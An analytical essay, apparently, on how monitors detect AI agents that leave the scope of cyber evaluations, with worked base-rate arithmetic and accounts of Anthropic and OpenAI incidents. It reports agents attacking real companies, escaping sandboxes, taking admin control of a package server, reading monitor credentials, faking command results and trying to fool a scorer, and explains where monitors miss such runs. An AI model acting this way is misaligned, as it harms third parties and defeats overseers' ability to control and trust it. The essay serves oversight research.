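A monitor can look for behavior that is rare in permitted runs. In an exercise that is supposed to be sealed, one example is a connection to an address outside the list of permitted targets. The classifier that Anthropic built after its incidents looks for a signal of this type, unexpected internet access.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a signal fires on 95% of harmful runs and on one permitted run in 10,000. The ratio r / f is then 9,500. On Anthropic's 141,006 runs, a reviewer would receive about 20 alerts, and nearly six would flag real harm.

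| Signal | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful runs caught, of 6 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-like behaviour (d′ = 0), low threshold | 95% | 95% | 5.7 | 133,950 | 0.004% |
| Attack-like behaviour (d′ = 0), high threshold | 2% | 2% | 0.1 | 2,820 | 0.004% |
| Example monitor (d′ = 3.7) | 95% | 2% | 5.7 | 2,820 | 0.2% |
| Example monitor, higher threshold | 49% | 0.01% | 3.0 | 14 | 17% |
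| Contact outside the permitted list | 95% | 0.01% | 5.7 | 14 | 29% |

The last two signals produce the same number of false alerts, but the one tied to scope catches nearly twice as many harmful runs. It uses who the agent is contacting, which distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones.

This advantage depends on how the exercise is set up. Agents on AISI's ranges were allowed to download tools. If every run had done so, a signal that fired on any outside contact would have flagged all 122 runs, and its precision would have been 8%, the same as the base rate. A monitor there would need a narrower signal, such as an agent opening an account or sending code to somebody else's project. If an exercise needs a software server that its designers left off the list of permitted targets, every run of that exercise will also raise a false alert, and the real number could be far above 14.

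### Counting runs or counting actions

So far the unit of analysis has been the run, but many monitors judge one action at a time. Axelsson, who faced the same difficulty, set his unit at ten log records and admitted that this partly avoided the question of how much a detector must see before anyone can say it has missed an intrusion.

Changing the unit changes the base rate. AISI catalogued 19 out-of-scope actions in its 122 runs. If each run had lasted 1,000 actions, that would be 19 in 122,000, and the example monitor, applied to single actions, would produce about 18 real alerts and 2,440 false ones. Its precision would be 0.7%, compared with 81% when it judged whole runs. (The comparison is rough, because an agent may need several commands to do what AISI counted as one action.)

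False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability p, the chance that a harmless run of n actions raises at least one false alert is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, the chance of at least one false alert is 63% in a run of 1,000 actions. For the Mythos 5 run that reached 1,881 actions, it would be 85%. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of actions, a false alert in a run of 1,000 is practically certain. To keep the chance at 2% for the whole run, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 50,000. The rate per action matters most where a single alert can stop the run. With the cyber classifiers on Anthropic's released models, for example, one flagged turn can end a session.

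The formula assumes that a monitor's error on one action does not change the chance of an error on the next. Real mistakes probably cluster. An agent may try the same login with 50 different passwords, and a monitor that misjudges the first attempt will probably misjudge the rest. If a run of 1,000 actions consisted of 20 such groups, and the monitor gave every action in a group the same verdict, the chance of at least one false alert would be about 2% instead of 63%. The reviewer would see false alerts in fewer runs but get dozens from each of those runs.

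The chance of catching harm also grows with the number of harmful actions in a run. A monitor that catches only 10% of harmful actions has a 96% chance of catching at least one in a run with 30 of them, again if its mistakes are independent. They may not be, because an agent that writes at every step that its surroundings are simulated can mislead the monitor about all 30.

One response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring them all makes a detector useless. An evaluator could, for instance, alert a person only after three flagged actions. In the run of 1,000 actions with p at 0.1%, that would cut the chance of a false alert from 63% to about 8%, but the agent could do more damage in the meantime. Waiting also helps little when the detector flags attack-like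 behaviour, because permitted runs keep producing flags. When Anthropic tried its cyber classifiers on the incident transcripts, they flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet.

### If machines read the alerts

An evaluator might argue that none of this matters once a language model can read every alert. Anthropic's wider search supports part of this argument, because Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, more than any team of people could have read.

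But a machine reader makes mistakes too. If Claude had wrongly reported 2% of those transcripts, people would have received 184,000 false reports. To keep false reports down to 100, it could have wrongly reported only one transcript in 92,000. Machine reading makes each alert much easier to examine, but precision still limits the share of reports worth a person's time.

In theory, running several monitors in sequence can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose a second monitor with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate checks the alerts from Anthropic's runs, 2,820 of which are false, and a third with the same rates checks the alerts the second one keeps. The second would leave about 56 false alerts and the third about one. Precision would rise to 9% and then to 82%, while overall recall would fall to 86%.

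This calculation assumes that readers make mistakes independently. Three similar models reading the same log tend to be wrong about the same runs, and a permitted attack looks like an attack to each of them. A later reader is more useful if it has information the earlier ones lacked, such as the exercise's scope or who owns an address.

People also have to make some decisions themselves, however easy reading becomes. When Anthropic's automated reviews flagged training environments as faulty, a person had to judge each one. During a freeze that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems such as broken tasks and ways to cheat.

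An evaluator could instead let the monitor end a run without waiting for a person. The evaluator would then lose test results to false alarms, as well as reading time. At a rate of 2% per run, about 2,820 of Anthropic's harmless runs would have ended early. If the monitor judged each action separately, the longest runs would be the most likely to end early, and the evaluator would lose much of its evidence about what a model can do when it keeps trying.

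## How automated monitors judged runs that left their scope

The 95% and 2% in these examples are invented. Measured rates are scarce because an evaluator can only measure recall on runs it knows to be harmful, and few such runs exist. After its incidents, Anthropic had complete records of agents attacking real systems. It ran several of its monitors over three of these records to see which monitors would have raised an alert. It left out the January incident, which it had found too recently to study in the same depth.

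### Three incidents and the monitors that missed them

The company built these monitors for different purposes. Its cyber classifiers are meant to stop customers from using Claude to hack other people, so they respond to hacking in general. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code looks for dangerous actions that the user probably did not intend. The offline monitor is mainly meant to catch an AI model sabotaging the company that runs it, but it should also catch unusually reckless behaviour.

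| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | about 1% | run flagged, no rate given | about 50% during the attack |
| Offline monitor without the agent's reasoning | about 50% | probably none | no rate given |

The task prompt alone is enough to trigger the cyber classifiers, so Anthropic also scored the agents' actions separately from the prompt. Each of three classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, so they would have blocked all three attacks. But if each turn of a permitted run had an independent 40% chance of being flagged, the run would have less than a 1% chance of getting through ten turns without being blocked.

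Auto mode checks each proposed action before execution, unless a rule already allows it. When auto mode denies an action, it sends the agent the reason, and after three denials in a row it prompts the user to approve or deny.

The internal research model's 7% may reflect the classifier's instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, since Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. The model scanned machines, got into one with passwords and access tokens, and downloaded files, all of which agents do on practice ranges. Mythos 5, by contrast, spent hundreds of actions trying to register email accounts and find a phone number, which few exercises require. Auto mode needs the capture-the-flag exemption to be usable on sanctioned attack tasks, but the exemption also covers a real break-in that resembles one.

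The three-denial rule further widens the difference between the runs. If denials fell at random, the user would get a question after about 7 actions on average in the Mythos 5 run and 11 in the Opus 4.7 run. In the internal model's run it would take about 3,100 actions, but that run had only 1,329. Real denials probably cluster, which would make the question come sooner. In an unattended test, however, there may be no user to answer it.

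A denial can also change what the agent does next, which a fixed transcript can't show, so Anthropic replayed a limited number of runs from the point of a denial. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was denied again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. The internal model rarely continued its attack after a denial, so even a few well-placed denials might have stopped it, but the 7% denial rate was too low to guarantee that.

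The 55% for Opus 4.7 may include many false alarms. The attack on the real company took up only about the last 260 of the run's 2,074 actions, and Anthropic does not say whether the percentage covers the whole run. If it does, auto mode would have denied nearly half of the actions against the permitted target, even if it denied every action against the real company.

Auto mode and the offline monitor each caught two of the three incidents. Auto mode missed the internal model's run because the attack looked like an exercise, while the offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 run because the agent wrote that it was in an exercise.

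Anthropic also reports that the blocking monitor it built after the incidents reliably catches this behaviour. The monitor's signal is tied to scope, so it has a better chance than the others of separating harmful runs from permitted ones. Anthropic gives no catch rate and no false-positive rate on ordinary exercises. It had also studied the incidents before building the monitor, so catching them is a weaker test than catching something new.

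### Should the monitor read the agent's reasoning?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated 72% of the results as part of a simulation. When security vendors' scanners installed its malicious package, for example, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise. The offline monitor read this reasoning along with the actions and mostly accepted it. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, the commands and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

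This suggests hiding the reasoning from the monitor, but the monitor would then probably have missed the internal model's run. It flagged nothing in that run's instructions, commands or results, and raised an alert only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks the harm may have been hard to detect from the rest of the transcript, where a stranger's machine looks like any other target.

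Even then, the warning probably came late. The model began breaking into neighbouring machines around action 772 but didn't recognise a real company's name until action 1,238, so a live monitor that depended on that recognition would have let more than 450 actions pass before raising an alert.

Opus 4.7 is an easier case for a monitor because it wrote openly that its target was real. A monitor can use that statement to check the agent's assumption that it has permission. The monitor flagged about half of the agent's actions during the attack.

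The agent's reasoning is therefore most useful to the monitor when it describes the situation correctly, and most harmful when it misdescribes the situation in a way that excuses the attack. Benchmarks may miss this problem. In an April 2026 update on the risks of its models, Anthropic reported tests of an earlier version of the monitor on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents attempt a harmful side task alongside their assigned work. The monitor caught 97% of attempts by agents that reasoned in writing and 94% by agents that did not. An agent pursuing a side task may give away its plan in its reasoning, but Mythos 5 had no such plan to reveal because it was openly working on its assignment.

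The jump from 1% to 50% is also weaker evidence against showing the monitor the agent's reasoning than it first appears. In a properly sealed exercise, an agent that writes "this is a simulation" is right, so hiding the reasoning removes a true explanation from all the permitted runs as well as a false excuse from the harmful one. Anthropic did not report how often the monitor flags permitted exercises without the reasoning. If it also flags half of their actions, then the monitor raised more alerts on Mythos 5 because it was detecting hacking, not because it had become better at recognising harm.

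An evaluator could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if either version flags the run. This would have caught every incident in these three transcripts. It would also produce both versions' false alarms, and nobody has published the combined total for sanctioned attack tasks. Anthropic has chosen to make the monitor harder to mislead. In the meantime, it runs an additional offline classifier on its internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

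What a model writes may also depend on who it expects to read it. In replays of the PyPI incident, researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers when asked normally, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect small, and it was measured in answers to questions, not in the model's reasoning. Still, it is some reason for a monitor to treat an agent's account of its own actions as possibly biased.

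Training can make this worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning triggers an alert, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, but in spring 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It later adapted its new blocking monitor for use during training, with changes meant to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the monitor.

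A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences to examine 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, though, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive. Outside evaluators who can't inspect the model's internals also can't use this method.

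It is uncertain how long written reasoning will remain useful. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how improvements in AI could weaken the methods people now use to monitor models and investigate incidents. The immediate risk for evaluators is building a monitor that works only while agents keep writing down what they are doing.

### From a flag to a reviewer

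The incident transcripts show how the monitors behave on harmful runs. For false alarms, the best published figures come from the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's use of AI agents, which it described in April 2026. One monitor reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning, while another also reads what came before, such as the user's instructions and the results of earlier commands.

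The narrower monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read, and the broader one flagged 1%. Nearly all of the traffic they read is presumably harmless, so both figures are close to false-positive rates. Most of that traffic is ordinary work such as programming, so the rates would probably be higher on sanctioned attack tasks, where permitted actions look hostile.

The offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during a sustained attack on real systems, about the same rate at which an earlier, broader version had flagged routine office work. That rate still produces about 19 flags in a run of 1,881 actions, but the number of flags would not have made the run stand out.

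The broader monitor originally gave its verdict immediately and flagged 0.3% of traffic. When Anthropic had it reason in writing first, it flagged more than three times as much. Its recall also rose, from 92% to 100% on invented transcripts of dangerous behaviour and from 70% to 93% on a set of 69 runs in which Mythos Preview had achieved a hidden objective. However, it caught only five of seven real transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk, while the older version had caught six. Seven is too few to show that the monitor got worse, but it did not improve on these transcripts, which resemble the July incidents more closely than the invented ones do.

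The length of the incident runs, which lasted for hours, is a further difficulty. On a benchmark of 20 difficult cases, the monitor caught 87%, but only 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless activity before each case. On the company's own, larger test set, however, the monitor caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens in front.

The broader monitor flags about 1% of a large company's AI traffic, which is more than people can read, so a second stage filters the flags. It discards 95% of them, summarises the rest and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. Out of 10,000 exchanges, the monitor would flag about 100 and the filter would keep 5. This spares the researchers a queue long enough to cause alert fatigue, but the filter can miss harm that the monitor caught.

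Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, so careless review was not the cause. Anthropic thinks they were missed because the filter, which was designed to save reviewers' attention, emphasised the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage.

Anthropic tested the filter by adding five transcripts of staged misbehaviour to a day's traffic, and the filter surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the true detection rate could be from about 28% to over 99%. The company updates the filter regularly without measuring how the changes affect recall.

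Much of the traffic never reaches a monitor. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that by the time of the incidents, the broader monitor was running on Opus 4.8 and checked 25% of the consequential actions from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. The blog presents these rates as the report's main finding.

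In long runs, the monitor's judgment matters at least as much as the sampling rate. If Anthropic had sampled 0.2% of the actions in a run as long as Mythos 5's, the monitor would have seen about four of them. A monitor that flagged 1% of such actions would have had less than a 4% chance of raising any flag, while one that flagged 50% would have had about an 85% chance. In a run of only 100 actions, the low sampling rate would be the main limit, because even the monitor that flagged 50% would have less than a 10% chance of raising a flag.

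ai.rud.is also places all the cyber incidents on the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is doubtful. Anthropic had said in April that the system did not cover most evaluations, and AISI's test ran on AISI's own systems. For the incidents themselves, the likelier problem is that no such monitor was running at all.

### Searching the records afterwards

Developers that keep their transcripts can search them later. Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, missed the January incident because it did not include the relevant transcripts, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

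thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses the late date of this search against the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal a model that had gone badly wrong. Agents had had unintended internet access in a great many runs, he points out, and nobody noticed until a review that another company's failure had prompted. The objection is strong as far as evaluations are concerned. It has less force against Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's agents, which covered far more of the activity it was designed for.

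The second search, of 481 million transcripts, also covered training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of agents working for other agents. Claude reviewed the 2% or so that showed signs of internet access and found the four known incidents again.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small check. A search with a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Recall is therefore unlikely to be much below 50%, but this check can't show whether it is closer to 60% or 99%. The people who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like.

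Encouragingly, Claude picked out the Mythos 5 run that the offline monitor had let through, even though the run was full of claims that everything was simulated. The offline monitor was looking for sabotage and recklessness, both of which depend partly on what the agent believes. Whether a transcript shows a connection to the internet is a simpler question, and the agent's claims affect the answer less. This explanation is a guess, because Anthropic does not report whether Claude read the agents' reasoning during the search.

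Transcripts record what went through the agent, but some evidence of harm lies elsewhere, such as in network logs, which would show where traffic went. In July, Anthropic conceded that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. US congressman Greg Casar asked the company whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, and wrote again when its reply did not answer the question. In an earlier hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI reports that this set off a security alert and that the agent did no damage.

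A search also can't find activity that nobody recorded. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August risk report in which an employee, whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

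A search can establish that particular incidents happened, when, and to whom, but not that there were no others. That was enough for Anthropic to notify the affected organisations. A search can also find faults before they cause harm. When Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal evaluations, it found no agent that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, but it did find several configuration errors that agents had used.

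A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. AISI's review of about 40,000 older transcripts covered less than 0.1% as many as Anthropic's wider search. But both searches are limited less by size than by which records survive, which signs the first pass checks for, and whether the harm left any trace in the text, so neither can show that an organisation's tests have never harmed anyone.

### What hindsight leaves out

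In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have detected this activity as unsafe. The agents were running without those guardrails, which include automatic review of their actions. OpenAI now plans to monitor the chain of thought more widely in its research systems.

The claim is plausible, since the agents stole credentials and ran code on another company's servers. But like Anthropic's results, it comes from a test that favours the monitor. Investigators start with a run they know is harmful and check whether the monitor flags it. They don't have to find that run among thousands of permitted attacks or deal with the false alarms. Anthropic's cyber classifiers scored perfectly on such a test, yet the company still can't use them in its evaluations.

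A fairer test would mix a few harmful runs into many ordinary exercises, all new to the monitor's developers, and give the monitor only the information it would have had at the time. The results would include the alerts on both groups and the number of actions the agent took before the first useful alert. Three transcripts are too few for such a test, even if they contain many actions, because a monitor's mistakes tend to cluster within a run.

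An alert in a replay also does not show that anyone would have stopped the run. OpenAI's responders let a run continue after the port-sweep alert in June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

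## Alerts put down to the test: the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

OpenAI's security tools raised alerts about its hacking tests on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026. Staff investigated each time and worked out roughly what had caused the alert. They shut the tests down for good only after the alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out of its systems.

The tests were runs of ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program, which runs separately from the agent, to retrieve a flag. Some tasks may be impossible, because 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from JFrog's package server, Artifactory, for which they shared a login.

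In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on this server, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI later disclosed that around then an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some cases of forbidden internet access. So the team had evidence a month before the June alert that agents were going beyond what their tasks allowed. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

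### 27 June: a port sweep from ExploitGym

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port sweep inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

It is unclear how much the responders understood that day. OpenAI mentions the message board and the stepping stone in the same sentence as their investigation, but that sentence may include things the company learned later. The responders evidently did not know that agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory the day before, because OpenAI found the first signs of that only in July.

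The responders knew which test the sweep came from, but they still needed to ask whether the test allowed it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint project of METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that the agents in the later attack were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt, so the exact wording isn't public (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Still, a task about one flaw in one program gives an agent no reason to sweep OpenAI's research network. A scan of the agent's own target might have been legitimate, and responders could have checked for that by comparing the swept addresses with the target's address.

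Stopping the run on 27 June would have cut the agents off two days before they first ran their own code on the package server, and would probably have prevented the outage that followed. It might not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from new runs that used a different flaw. Recognising the sweep as out of scope would have mattered more because it would have raised questions, such as how the agents had got that far and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. The team that had noticed the forbidden internet access in May could have answered the second question.

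### 5 to 7 July: repairing the server and restarting the tests

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings. They opened a security incident and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours later. They also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

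The responders to this alert knew that somebody had taken over the server. They concluded that the server was vulnerable and needed repair, and nobody dismissed the alert as part of the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. The rebuild erased the board, but only as a side effect. By then, people at OpenAI had seen the board, the forbidden internet access, a sweep of the internal network and a takeover of the package server. The response leaders knew only part of this when the tests restarted.

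They had asked how the agents got in, but they had not asked about scope: why agents with a narrow assignment were attacking the package server at all, and whether they would try again. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve, and repairing the server did not change that. Repairing a server after a human break-in leaves the intruder outside, but after this repair OpenAI launched tens of thousands of new agents with access to the server.

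Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues studied. Asking about scope had the best chance of protecting Hugging Face when OpenAI was deciding whether to restart the tests. OpenAI could have kept them off until it had a monitor that would detect agents leaving again.

### Two weeks without a reported alert

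OpenAI's account of the incident includes no alert between 5 and 19 July. During that time, agents built a new message board, found working Hugging Face logins left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI was not running its monitors for written reasoning on these evaluations, but it says its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in.

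At least one event could have produced a useful alert. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox onto the host machine and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then got around them through Artifactory. Blocked connections like this one are much better evidence of an out-of-scope action than a port sweep, provided ordinary software on the same machine doesn't cause many of them. OpenAI does not say whether the blocked connection raised an alert.

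OpenAI also did not knowingly end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had attributed the attack to an AI agent, so OpenAI could also have checked whether any of its own agents had been in contact with Hugging Face. It would have found from its records that they had. As early as May, agents in an unrelated research workload had used exposed logins to create a repository there. This check is much easier to think of in hindsight, because at the time the attacker could have been anyone with a capable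 model.

### 19 July: the same test, the opposite decision

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access credentials. Responders again traced an alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37.

During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They took control of a machine underneath their sandbox and created another administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them captured the flag it had been assigned.

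The link to ExploitGym had been treated in June as a reason to leave the run alone, but in July responders used it to identify which runs to stop. The activity was more obviously serious this time, and Hugging Face's disclosure three days earlier may have made people more cautious, although OpenAI says it had no indication yet that the two were related.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

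The alert that led to this discovery was about an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have had to learn from Hugging Face that the agents were its own. AISI was similarly lucky with its Tor alert.

### Finding the source is not clearing the alert

In an ordinary company, staff can often close an alert about a port sweep once they trace it to the IT department's vulnerability scanner, because the scanner does what somebody configured it to do. An agent, however, chooses its own next command, so the operator's permission to run the test doesn't extend to everything the agent does during it.

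Suppose a research network produces 100 port-sweep alerts. Ninety come from agents scanning permitted targets, five from agents that have left their scope and five from human intruders. If a responder traces one of these alerts to an evaluation, they can rule out the intruders. Five of the 95 remaining alerts come from out-of-scope agents, so the chance that an agent has left its scope rises from 5% to 5.3%.

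Tracing can't separate a permitted scan from an out-of-scope one because both come from an evaluation. It does show whether somebody has broken in, which is what security staff are used to checking. That may be why it seemed sufficient in June.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it goes further, writing that they "should have", and names weak escalation as one of the causes of the incident. OpenAI has since told responders to pause activity after the most severe alerts unless they can quickly establish a false positive. That rule would not have helped in June if responders had taken the link to ExploitGym as proof of a false positive.

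### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, out of at least tens of thousands launched.

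Harm was therefore not especially rare in these runs. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 63% of those flagged by the example monitor, with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, would have been attackers. With 50,000 agents, the share would have been about 40%. Too many false alarms due to a very low base rate is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of alerts in July. The base rate at the time of the June alert is unknown.

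The agents often knew that the attack was out of scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. These agents' reasoning would have been easier to monitor than Mythos 5's.

The investigators also disagree with the motive OpenAI (2026) gave in its first disclosure, on 21 July, which was to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up their main message board. But the agents believed the automated scorer would check how they had got the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so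 the agents could have passed without the attack.

This belief also led some agents to falsify their records. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked command results, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fake results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record. A person responding to an alert can check it against the log only if the log is accurate.

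Wijk and colleagues describe serious limits to their investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

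In a summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation process were outside the agreed scope. The investigators can say a good deal about what the agents did in July, but not why the on-call staff let the June run continue. OpenAI's report records the advice but gives no reason for it.

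### Was it alert fatigue?

The responders investigated the June alert and correctly identified the test behind it, which people with severe alert fatigue might not have done. They also took the July alerts seriously. Fatigue can't explain the two weeks in between unless there were alerts that OpenAI has not disclosed.

A milder form of fatigue could still have affected the June decision if staff had seen so many harmless port sweeps that they checked only where this one came from. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff were handling, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. Its plan to introduce "higher-fidelity signals" may mean that the old signals produced too many false alarms, but security teams promise better signals after most incidents.

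On the public evidence, the better explanation is that responders drew the wrong conclusion from a correct trace, and that earlier warnings did not reach the people who needed them. More alerts of the same kind would not have fixed either problem.

OpenAI's alert log for the weeks before 27 June would show how many port sweeps the staff had seen and how many came from evaluations. If the June alert was one of the first, fatigue is unlikely. If there had been hundreds before it, ticket times and log-access records would show whether staff had gradually given port sweeps less attention while still examining other alerts fully.

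If written instructions told on-call staff to close any alert from an approved evaluation, a well-rested person on a quiet day would have made the same decision. The ticket from 27 June might show why the on-call staff thought the run could continue and who received their advice. Messages from the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May would show who received its warning.

The public account has changed since the July disclosure, which credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and mentioned no earlier alerts. On 6 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found the agents' messages in early July. The June alert and the May sighting became public on 26 August. OpenAI was still investigating during these weeks, which may explain the changes, but they are a reason to expect that the record is still incomplete.

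State inquiries may reveal more about what happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late August as part of an investigation into the incident, and that other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

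## False alarms in security operations centres

OpenAI has not said how many alerts its on-call staff were handling in June, but researchers have counted the alerts at another organisation and compared them with the attacks it suffered. Large organisations usually have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their networks for intruders. These teams dealt with authorised attacks long before AI agents began carrying them out, because organisations scan their own networks for weaknesses and hire outsiders to try to break in.

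### From sensor to analyst

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a typical security operations centre (SOC). A central system collects output from sensors such as firewalls, network intrusion detectors, antivirus programs and server logs, converts it to a common format and applies rules. Some rules look for a single pattern, such as a known piece of malicious code. Others combine events from several sensors, and analysts often write these themselves to suit the network they protect. When a rule matches, the system puts an alert in a queue and gives it a priority.

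A junior analyst takes an alert from the queue, looks up the machine and its recent activity, and decides whether to close the alert or escalate it. Many SOCs have a playbook that lists the steps for each kind of alert. Senior analysts investigate escalated alerts, and incident responders contain any attack.

Some SOCs belong to the organisation they protect, while others are outside companies that monitor many customers' networks. A lead analyst at one such company said that his team had the authority only to notify customers, not to shut anything down. An engineer at another said that analysts were afraid not to report an alert to the customer, so they reported a lot of them to be safe. Analysts can therefore pass false alarms on to customers instead of filtering them out.

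### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Only 5 agreed that their tools frequently missed attacks, though analysts may never learn about the attacks their tools miss.

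The paper's title comes from one interviewee's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Practitioners' figures in the survey varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

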